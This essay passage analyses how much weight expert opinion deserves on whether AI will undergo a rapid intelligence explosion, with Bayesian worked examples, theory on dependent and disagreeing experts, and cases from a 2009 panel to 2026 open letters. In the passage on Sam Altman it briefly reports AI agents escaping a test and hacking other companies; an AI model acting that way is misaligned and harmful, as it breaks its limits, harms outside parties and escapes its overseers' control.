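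People also choose their speciality partly because of what they already believe, which can make a group of experts look more convinced than the evidence justifies. Suppose 5 per cent of 1,000 AI researchers expect an intelligence explosion. If 40 per cent of them specialise in the subject, compared with 1 per cent of the other researchers, and studying it changes nobody's mind, the speciality will have 20 believers and nine or ten doubters. About two-thirds of its experts will then expect an explosion, compared with 5 per cent of the whole profession.

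Those specialists may still know more about takeoff than anyone else. But the fact that most of them expect an explosion adds little to the arguments that attracted them to the speciality. We would learn more from knowing how many people entered it as doubters and became convinced, and how many entered convinced and became doubters. Specialists may also examine their arguments less thoroughly, since the people most likely to find the flaws have gone to work on something else.

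### Whether the fashion had turned by 2026

In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Two years later, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, along with many of their bosses, signed a public warning that AI development might accelerate out of control.

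Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI were among those who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that there was "a real risk" that AI would then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

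akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, copied the list on the day the letter came out, when it had 1,134 signatures. Anthropic employees accounted for 533 of them. Almost a quarter of all signatories, 267 people, were anonymous, so either they still saw some risk in signing openly or they simply preferred privacy.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi reproduces a slightly later count, which Andrew Trask compared with staff numbers from LinkedIn.

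| Company | Share of staff who signed (per cent) | Staff | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8 | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3 | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9 | 10,219 | 199 |

The Google share is probably too high, because the signatories include staff from other parts of Google. Across the three companies, about 4 per cent of employees had signed. The rest may have disagreed, been afraid to sign or not yet heard of the letter, so we can't tell from the count what the typical employee thinks.

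Anthropic's much higher share has several plausible explanations. The company attracts people who already worry about AI, its chief executive had signed, and the request suited its public position. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, so their employees could sign without defying their employers. These employees faced little of the pressure that academics described in the interviews, and some may have felt pressure to sign.

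The letter also shows what a joint text leaves out. Its only statement on takeoff speed is that the acceleration is hard to predict and might be dangerous. People who put the chance of an intelligence explosion at 5 per cent and people who put it at 90 could both sign that. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" in a personal comment. His colleague Dean Ball, who wrote *Iron Makes Iron*, also signed, but said he didn't know whether it would ever be necessary to slow AI down.

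Nate Soares, of the institute where Yudkowsky works, complained that the signatories had softened the danger. He objected particularly to the opening sentence, that AI could help create a dramatically better future but "that outcome is not guaranteed". He thinks experts actually disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 per cent or above 90 per cent. thezvi agrees that the text is ambiguous on purpose, but defends this as necessary to get so many important people to sign. The organisers may well have made a sensible compromise, but a reader trying to learn what the signatories believe about takeoff will learn little more from the letter than from the 2009 panel's one sentence.

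Eminent academics have also become more willing to discuss the subject in public. In October 2025, five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, signed the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues alongside scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic. Horvitz, who co-chaired the 2009 panel, also signed it.

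Hinton and Bengio take the question seriously, but they have little to fear from a hiring committee, so their example doesn't show that a PhD student can safely do the same. Field and colleagues note that ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, scheduled a workshop on recursive self-improvement for 2026. That is a better sign for junior researchers because it gives them a respectable place to present such work.

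In September 2026, the host who introduced Naam's essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) described belief in a fast takeoff as widespread among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and safety advocates. He gave no count, and he was introducing an essay by a sceptic, so people could still voice scepticism. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, argues that nobody can now dismiss the case for imminent superintelligence as the talk of charlatans, though his title suggests that some readers still do.

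The change also varies by region. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people on the Chinese social network Weibo didn't think an intelligence explosion was possible, and that Chinese AI companies cared more about useful products. Several Europeans described similar scepticism. A researcher's incentives may now depend as much on location as on whether the employer is a company or a university.

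People's public statements may have changed more than their beliefs. In the AI Impacts surveys, which don't publish names with answers, the median view of the argument for an intelligence explosion didn't change between 2016 and 2023. But the 2023 survey predates most of the progress that people cited in 2026. Changes of mind since then could explain the new openness just as well as weaker stigma could, and only a newer anonymous survey could distinguish the two explanations.

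### How far to discount an interested opinion

A statement is weaker evidence when the speaker has an incentive to make it, because they might have said it even if it were false. The incentive doesn't show that the statement is false. If a company would announce rapid progress whether or not it had made any, the announcement shouldn't change a reader's opinion. A reader who concludes that progress must be slow, because the company has shares to sell, is making a mistake. Likewise, if the academics on the AAAI panel would have sounded sceptical in any case, their scepticism is little evidence for a slow takeoff and no evidence for a fast one.

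A statement that harms the speaker's interests is stronger evidence, because people seldom do that for a claim they don't believe. It still shows only that the speaker believes the claim, and a sincere person can be wrong. Working out how much a statement harms the speaker's interests also takes some care.

*Pacing the Frontier* shows the difficulty, because its parts involve different incentives. The claim that companies are close to automating AI research helps them raise money, so it deserves less trust. The claim that the resulting systems might escape human control invites regulation, so it is more credible. The request for tools to slow everyone down goes against the companies' interest in growing quickly. But as Nolan reports, a company that slowed down alone would risk falling behind less cautious rivals, while a rule that binds them all removes that risk. Companies also give up much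 less by asking for preparations than by slowing down.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is a similar case. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes him as a leading proponent of faster AI development, yet in July 2026 he said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt. Although this appears to go against his interests, he also had reasons to sound cautious. OpenAI's own agents had just escaped from a test and hacked at least two other companies. The incident had already forced OpenAI to pause training, so slowing the whole industry would have hurt it less than pausing alone.

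The interviews contain less prominent examples that may be better evidence. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, although academics were generally more doubtful. One researcher at a frontier company expected gradual change and rejected the idea that self-improvement would suddenly start working. Both disagreed with the usual opinion at their workplace. They risked little by doing so because they spoke anonymously. But anonymity also reduces the pressure on everyone to say what is expected, which is a reason to trust anonymous interviews and surveys more than signed letters.

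Outsiders can also look for a source with less at stake than the AI companies. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, reported on its visit to Anthropic. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Many forecasters then predicted that AI would reach major milestones sooner than they had previously estimated. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi asks why they needed three people from METR before they believed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

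METR has no shares to sell, which is a fair reason to give its report some weight. But METR isn't entirely independent, because it relied on Anthropic for access. Karpf quotes another critic who thinks Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority whenever it liked. Karpf adds that outside evaluators who work beside much better-paid company staff will eventually apply for the same jobs. The report deserves more weight than a company announcement, but less than an inspection that the company could neither refuse nor edit.

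According to Ball, the sceptics of METR's report included David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, which both compete with Anthropic. Critics complained that Anthropic had removed much of the data from the public version, or pointed out that its spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities. Employees of rival companies have an obvious interest in doubting Anthropic's lead, but their motives hardly matter here because anyone can see that data are missing, and anyone with the spending figures could check the other point. The AAAI panel gave no reasons that a reader could check, so its members' possible motives matter much more.

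## How much weight to give an opinion whose reasoning is not shown

The likelihood ratio is the probability of hearing the experts' verdict if it is right, divided by the probability of hearing it if it is wrong. The experts' haste, motives and past accuracy all affect this ratio.

Suppose experts would voice scepticism about a fast takeoff 40 per cent of the time if one were coming and 80 per cent of the time if not. The ratio of the two is 0.5, so someone who began with even odds should move to odds of one to two, or a 33 per cent belief in a fast takeoff. If experts would voice scepticism 80 per cent of the time either way, the ratio is 1 and their scepticism should not change anyone's estimate.

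### A formula for an unexplained verdict

Usually a reader knows that an expert is sceptical but not whether the expert has analysed the problem. Let s be the share of snap judges among such experts. A snap judge voices scepticism with probability a1 if a fast takeoff is coming and a2 if it is not. For experts who have analysed the problem, the probabilities are b1 and b2. The likelihood ratio of a sceptical verdict is then

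(s·a1 + (1−s)·b1) / (s·a2 + (1−s)·b2)

The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured any of these inputs. Suppose experts who have analysed the problem are sceptical 30 per cent of the time if a fast takeoff is coming and 80 per cent of the time if it is not. Suppose also that experts who make snap judgements are sceptical 90 per cent of the time either way, because they react to how the idea sounds. The table shows how likely a reader who starts at 50 per cent should consider a fast takeoff after hearing one sceptical verdict. The last row is based instead on Hanson's view that snap judgements carry some information.

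| Share of snap judges | Snap judges sceptical if a fast takeoff is coming | Snap judges sceptical if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief in a fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.38 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 90% | 0.71 | 41% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 90% | 0.94 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 0.84 | 46% |

The ratio gives only the size of the change from a reader's starting estimate. A reader who starts at 10 per cent ends at 4 per cent if every expert has done the analysis. If nine-tenths of the experts made snap judgements that would have been the same whatever the truth, the reader ends at just over 9 per cent.

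Yudkowsky and Hanson seemed to be arguing about s, since they disagreed over whether the panel had made a snap judgement. But s matters only if snap judges are worse than those who analyse the question at telling whether a fast takeoff is coming. If snap judges were sceptical 34 per cent of the time when a fast takeoff was coming and 90 per cent of the time when it was not, a sceptical verdict would lower belief in a fast takeoff to 27 per cent even if nobody on the panel had analysed the question.

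The dispute is therefore about a1 and a2, and whether a researcher's quick reaction would be different if a fast takeoff were coming. The reaction might differ if it draws on research experience, but not if the idea merely reminds the researcher of science fiction. Lowering a1 to 0.5 in the table's last row takes belief to 35 per cent. That is a bigger change than when half the experts have done real analysis and the others' reactions carry no information, which takes belief to 41 per cent.

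Yudkowsky also argued that anyone with a deep analysis would normally present it, which is a reason to raise s when an expert gives no reasons. Suppose half of all experts have analysed the problem and 60 per cent of those would publish their reasoning. Then 71 per cent of the experts who publish none are snap judges, and belief after a sceptical verdict is 46 per cent instead of 41. This inference holds only if the experts had a chance to explain themselves. The chairs of the 2009 panel could have done so in their report, but respondents to a tick-box survey could not, so the respondents' silence is not evidence of how hard they thought.

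With these numbers, dissent carries more weight than agreement. If nine-tenths of experts make snap judgements, and those judgements are sceptical 90 per cent of the time, a sceptical verdict lowers belief by about a point. A favourable verdict raises it to 59 per cent, because it is more likely to come from someone who has looked into the question. In a company where most people assume a fast takeoff, a sceptic's opinion would carry more weight for the same reason.

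### Why ten panellists are not ten witnesses

Several opinions that are each weak evidence can together be strong evidence. If ten panellists each make up their own mind and give a sceptical verdict with a likelihood ratio of 0.84, the ratios multiply to about 0.18, which lowers belief in a fast takeoff from 50 to 15 per cent. Multiplying them is valid only if the verdicts are conditionally independent, meaning that once we fix whether a fast takeoff is coming, one panellist's scepticism makes another's no more likely.

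Goldman's *Experts* (2001) shows that a second expert's agreement can add nothing when the two opinions are not independent. It splits the likelihood ratio for two experts who agree into two factors. The first is the ratio for the first expert alone. The second is the probability that the second expert agrees if the first is right, divided by the probability that the second agrees if the first is wrong. If the two probabilities are equal, this factor is 1 and the second expert adds nothing. Even someone who follows a colleague only 40 per cent of the time adds nothing if that figure is the same whether or not the colleague is right.

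Panellists can be in this position without copying one another, because they learned from the same teachers, attended the same conferences and remember the same broken promises about AI. Suppose nine of ten panellists take their scepticism from the general attitude of their field. The probability that this attitude is dismissive is 80 per cent if a fast takeoff is coming and 90 per cent if it is not, so the nine opinions together count as one weak snap judgement. The tenth panellist has analysed the problem, so the earlier figures of 30 and 80 per cent apply.

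If all ten are sceptical, belief falls from 50 to 25 per cent. The analyst alone would have brought it down to 27, so the other nine together lower it by only two more points. But if the analyst is the only one who dissents, belief should rise to 76 per cent, even though a chair could honestly describe either panel as sceptical overall.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that laypeople may treat experts as independent unless they have a reason not to. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field are so often influenced by the same third person. He allows that scientists who criticise one another's work may deserve a presumption of partial independence. That presumption would have helped the panel very little in 2009, since few AI researchers had published anything about takeoff for a colleague to criticise.

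Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that dependent opinions can add evidence, and that the formal argument against this relies on an illegitimate assumption. If researchers adopt the opinions of colleagues who have often been right about hard questions, a large following is some evidence of good judgement. Goldman's second factor can allow for this, because such followers are more likely to follow someone who is right. But nobody has a record of being right about takeoff that followers could use to choose whom to follow.

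When people sensibly defer to each other, their opinions also overlap. *In defence of epistemic modesty*, an online essay on deferring to others, gives the example of Adam, who thinks something 80 per cent likely, and Beatrice and Charlie, who would each say 40 per cent on their own. The average is 53. But if Beatrice first averages her figure with Adam's and says 60, and Charlie then averages Adam's 80, Beatrice's 60 and his own 40, he gets 60, because he has counted Adam's opinion one and a half times.

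One remedy is to ask people what they thought before they heard anyone else's opinion. The AAAI panel instead held months of discussion before producing a joint summary. Discussion can improve a judgement by exposing mistakes, but it leaves an outsider with something closer to one independent opinion than to twenty-five.

### When two people cannot agree to disagree

Hanson thought that Yudkowsky should have taken the bare fact of disagreement more seriously, and a mathematical result supports his view. The game theorist Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that two people must give an event the same probability if they have the same prior and their current probabilities are common knowledge. Having the same prior means that they would believe the same things if they had the same information. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows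 theirs, and so on indefinitely.

The proof starts from all the situations consistent with what is common knowledge between the two people. The first person gives the same probability in every one of them, say 70 per cent, though for different reasons in different situations, so the average across them must be 70 per cent. The second person's probability is also the same in every situation, so it must equal the second person's average. Because the two people share a prior, their averages are equal, and the second person must also give 70 per cent.

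Two people can know each other's opinions and still disagree, as a card version of Aumann's example shows. A card is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and Ann and Bob each estimate the probability that it is 1 or 4. The card is 1. Ann can see only whether it is in the lower pair or the upper pair, so she knows it is 1 or 2 and puts the probability at 1/2. Bob can see only whether it is 4, so he knows it is 1, 2 or 3 and puts the probability at 1/3. Each knows what the other is able to check, so each can work out the other's answer, yet they still disagree.

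The reason is that Bob cannot rule out the 3. If the card were 3, Ann would not know whether Bob's answer was a third or a certain yes, so their answers are not common knowledge. They can resolve this by telling each other their answers. Once Bob says "a third", Ann knows the card is not 4, and she still says "a half". She would have said "zero" if the card were 3, so Bob learns that it is 1 or 2 and moves to a half as well.

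Another of Aumann's examples is closer to the situation of someone reading the panel's report. Two people want to know how likely a coin is to land heads, and both start by treating every possible bias as equally likely. One sees three heads and a tail and estimates the chance of heads at two-thirds, while the other sees one head and three tails and estimates it at one-third. They tell each other their estimates but not how many tosses they saw, and either estimate could also have come from a single toss.

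The first person can't know how far to move their estimate without knowing what tosses the other's "a third" is based on. If the other saw a single tail, the best combined estimate is 57 per cent. If they saw one head in four tosses, it is 50 per cent, and if they saw three heads in ten, it is 44 per cent. Aumann says that each may be inclined to give more weight to their own tosses, though further exchanges should bring their estimates together. The panel's readers had neither a fraction nor any further exchange.

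*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) reviews later work that weakened several of the theorem's conditions. People need not be sure of what they have in common. If they see only a small chance that one of them is lying or has misheard, their opinions can differ only slightly. They can also have many biases, as long as each person has a rational core that corrects for biased impressions, much as a good chief executive corrects for reports from unreliable staff.

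The assumption of a common prior is much harder to drop. If people can reasonably start from different beliefs before seeing any evidence, they need not agree. Scholars dispute which differences are reasonable. Cowen and Hanson tentatively conclude that most disagreements persist because people assume they reason better than others, while disapproving of others who assume the same.

Yudkowsky said in 2009 that he would worry much more about the theorem if the other side knew his arguments, took them very seriously, took the problem of disagreeing with him in particular seriously, and felt the gravity of making him change his mind. None of this was true of the panel. He did not think people become more like ideal reasoners by imitating the way ideal reasoners end up agreeing. Hanson strongly disagreed that other people's views are worth considering only if one is sure that they know one's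 arguments, know the research on disagreement, or are rational.

Yudkowsky was right that Aumann's agreement theorem did not apply, because his opinion and the panel's were nowhere near common knowledge and the panel had stated no probability for his to match. But Hanson's argument did not need the theorem. The panel's scepticism is evidence against a fast takeoff, even if its members have never heard of Yudkowsky, provided they are more likely to be sceptical when no fast takeoff is coming than when one is. Yudkowsky himself accepted that another person's opinion should worry us if we suspect they know something we do not.

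Some years later, in *Prefer Contrarian Questions*, Hanson advised contrarians to study neglected questions but to be reluctant to disagree with others about the answers. Once other people engage with such a question "in some detail", he says, the contrarian should take their views very seriously, even if the contrarian has studied it far more. Yudkowsky could accept much of that, but would ask whether the panel had engaged with the question in any detail.

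### What a layperson can check

Philosophers disagree about how strongly an expert's opinion alone supports a claim. Moti Mizrahi has argued that an expert saying something does not make it significantly more likely to be true, and Seidel (2014) replies that many appeals to expert opinion are strong. We don't need a general answer, because the likelihood ratio can be far from 1 for a chemist on chemistry and close to 1 for the same chemist on the stock market.

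Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between rival experts: the arguments they give, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials and what qualified people think of them, their interests and biases, and their track records. The philosopher John Hardwig called a layperson's trust in experts blind, since the layperson doesn't have the experts' reasons. Goldman answers that the layperson can still have reasons to think that an expert has good ones. Yudkowsky asks for evidence of this kind when he sets the lower standard that experts should at least show they had done some work.

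A listener who can't follow a technical argument can still notice when one expert rebuts every point and the other never answers. Goldman counts this as some evidence that the first has greater expertise, though he warns that a practised speaker can fake it. The comparison also works only if both sides take part, and Hanson notes in *Contrarian Excuses* that critics have less patience than advocates.

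A known interest in the outcome reduces the weight an opinion deserves. Goldman gives the example of a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the papers funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. If half the drugs work and 95 per cent of company-funded papers are favourable, then even if every drug that works gets a favourable paper, so do 90 per cent of those that don't. A favourable company-funded paper can therefore raise belief that a drug works from 50 per cent to at most 53 per cent. A favourable paper funded by a non-profit could raise it to as much as 81 per cent. Some of the difference may be innocent, since companies may test more promising drugs. A bias that a whole field shares is harder to spot, because a layperson who asks for a second opinion will hear the same bias again.

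According to Goldman, track records may be the best evidence of the five. For example, only a specialist can say today whether an eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe in April 2130, but anyone there at the time will be able to see whether the prediction was right. A layperson can therefore judge experts by their past predictions that have since become easy to check. No prediction about AI takeoff speed has become easy to check yet.

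### Weighing the 2009 panel

The AAAI panel's members have very strong credentials, but mostly in building AI systems. Their report gives no arguments to compare with anyone else's and presents the members' agreement as a single overall view, so it is best to count it as one opinion.

Months of discussion make it less likely that the panel's verdict was a snap judgement. If the chance of a snap judgement is only 30 per cent, and snap judgements carry the small amount of information Hanson would claim for them, the verdict lowers a reader's probability from 50 to 35 per cent. At the other extreme, if the chance is 90 per cent and snap judgements carry no information, the reader's probability falls only to 49 per cent.

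Even in the generous calculation, the illustrative numbers may overstate how well analysis in 2009 could tell the two cases apart. Nobody then had estimates of r for language models, or records of the length of tasks AI could complete. If panellists who analysed the question would have been sceptical 60 per cent of the time even with a fast takeoff coming, the generous calculation gives 44 per cent instead of 35.

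The verdict is even weaker evidence about speed because its wording also covers panellists who only doubted that machines would soon do AI research. For a reader in 2026, the panel's view adds to the later evidence only if its members knew something that the later work leaves out. They may have, but Horvitz and Selman did not record it.

### Weighing the 2023 survey

The 2023 AI Impacts survey has far more respondents and provides a check on the illustrative numbers. If nine-tenths of researchers made snap judgements, and those judgements were as sceptical as in the table, at least 75 per cent of researchers should have been sceptical. Of the 299 who judged the argument for an intelligence explosion, only 47 per cent gave it less than an even chance. So either AI researchers' snap judgements are much less dismissive than those in the table, or they had become so by 2023.

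It might be better to assume that people in this group who make snap judgements split evenly whatever the truth is. If they make up nine-tenths of respondents, each sceptical answer lowers a reader's belief from 50 per cent by about two and a half points, and each favourable answer raises it by about the same amount. A nearly even split therefore leaves the reader's belief close to 50 per cent.

Treating the respondents as independent witnesses would give a very different and absurd result. With about 140 sceptical answers and 159 others, the ratios multiply to 9 and belief rises to 90 per cent. If ten of those 159 people had ticked a lower box, it would be 55 per cent. A difference of ten answers could easily come from who happened to open the e-mail. The respondents answered separately, so they did not influence one another in a meeting, but they may have had similar educations or read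 the same news about AI.

The survey is more useful as evidence against the claim that experts have settled the matter. If AI researchers widely knew of a decisive argument on either side, their answers would probably not be spread so evenly over the five bands. This spread is a weak reason to change a probability of 30 or 60 per cent, but a fair reason to question someone who gives 1 or 99 per cent and cites expert opinion in support.

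### Weighing the 2026 paper and its authors

Chan and colleagues show their reasoning, so a reader can judge the estimates of r and the frictions directly and give much less attention to who signed. But the 22 names are impressive, and many people will hear them before reading the argument. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the reinforcement learning pioneer Andrew Barto and the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Four authors list an AI developer as an affiliation: Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI), Jack Clark (Anthropic), Horvitz (Microsoft) and the economist Anton Korinek (Anthropic and the University of Virginia).

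The paper gives no personal probabilities, so its list of names is little guide to how likely each author thinks an intelligence explosion is. Its central claim is that "preliminary evidence suggests" an explosion is possible and that governments should prepare. Someone who put the chance at 10 per cent could sign that. Suppose such a group would sign with probability 0.9 if a fast takeoff were coming and 0.8 if it were not. Their signing then raises the probability of a fast takeoff from 50 to 53 per cent, about as small a shift as the panel's scepticism produced in the other direction. People who thought the idea was nonsense would presumably have declined to sign, and there is no list of them.

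Several authors also built models or gathered figures that the paper cites. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth wrote an earlier analysis of software-driven explosions, the kind the paper examines. Davidson and Korinek co-wrote the theoretical model that is the paper's only evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion. Davidson was also first author of a study that Chan and colleagues cite to suggest that improving models after their main training might avoid the need for long training runs. Clark co-wrote the Anthropic report that is the paper's source for how much of the company's code AI writes.

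In a small field, the people who know most about a model are often the people who made it. A reader who counts Davidson's model as evidence should therefore not also count his signature as an independent opinion of it.

The estimates of r come from outside the group, since neither Ho nor Whitfill is an author. But Whitfill also co-wrote the analysis of whether compute would hold researchers back and the study of whether the feedback loop already sustains itself, so a mistaken assumption of his could affect three of the main sources. In his favour, the compute analysis has two opposing results, which one would not expect from someone determined to find an explosion.

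The paper's 22 signatories did not necessarily all check its calculations. Its forecast of a tenfold speed-up uses a value of λ that is hard to reconcile with its own warning about duplicated work. This is a better reason to adjust the forecast than the signatories' eminence is to accept it.

### Eric Horvitz in 2009 and 2026

Horvitz co-chaired the panel that was sceptical of an intelligence explosion, and seventeen years later he signed a paper warning that AI research might soon trigger one. He may seem like a convert. Bennington argues in *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion* (2020) that an expert's change of mind can carry extra weight if it seems to rest on evidence and no bias explains it. One of his examples is the physicist Richard Muller, a climate sceptic who came to accept that climate change was real and mainly caused by humans.

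Muller said that he had changed his mind, but Horvitz did not say this in either of his two texts. In 2009 he and Selman were reporting a group's views, and he may have been more worried than most of its members. In 2026 he signed a statement about what is possible. Someone who thought throughout that the chance was 5 per cent, and that this was high enough to call for preparation against something so serious, could have written the first text and signed the second.

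The two texts may not concern quite the same event. Horvitz and Selman do not say how quickly an intelligence explosion would happen. Chan and colleagues include speed in their definition, though they call a precise definition "tricky" and leave it to future work.

As co-chair, Horvitz was better placed than almost anyone to know the panel's missing rationale, yet in 2026 he signed his name to the view that an explosion is a serious possibility. Either the rationale was never meant to rule one out, or he no longer found it strong enough to do so. The panel may still have been right to be sceptical on the evidence of its day. If its main reason was that machines could not do research, for example, that reason was sound in 2009 and has weakened now that AI writes most of the code at the companies that build it.

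If Horvitz did change his mind, a change of employer wasn't the reason, since he was at Microsoft both times, though the company has much more at stake in AI now. He could clear up most of this by publishing the probability he would have given in 2009, the one he gives today, and the reason for any difference.
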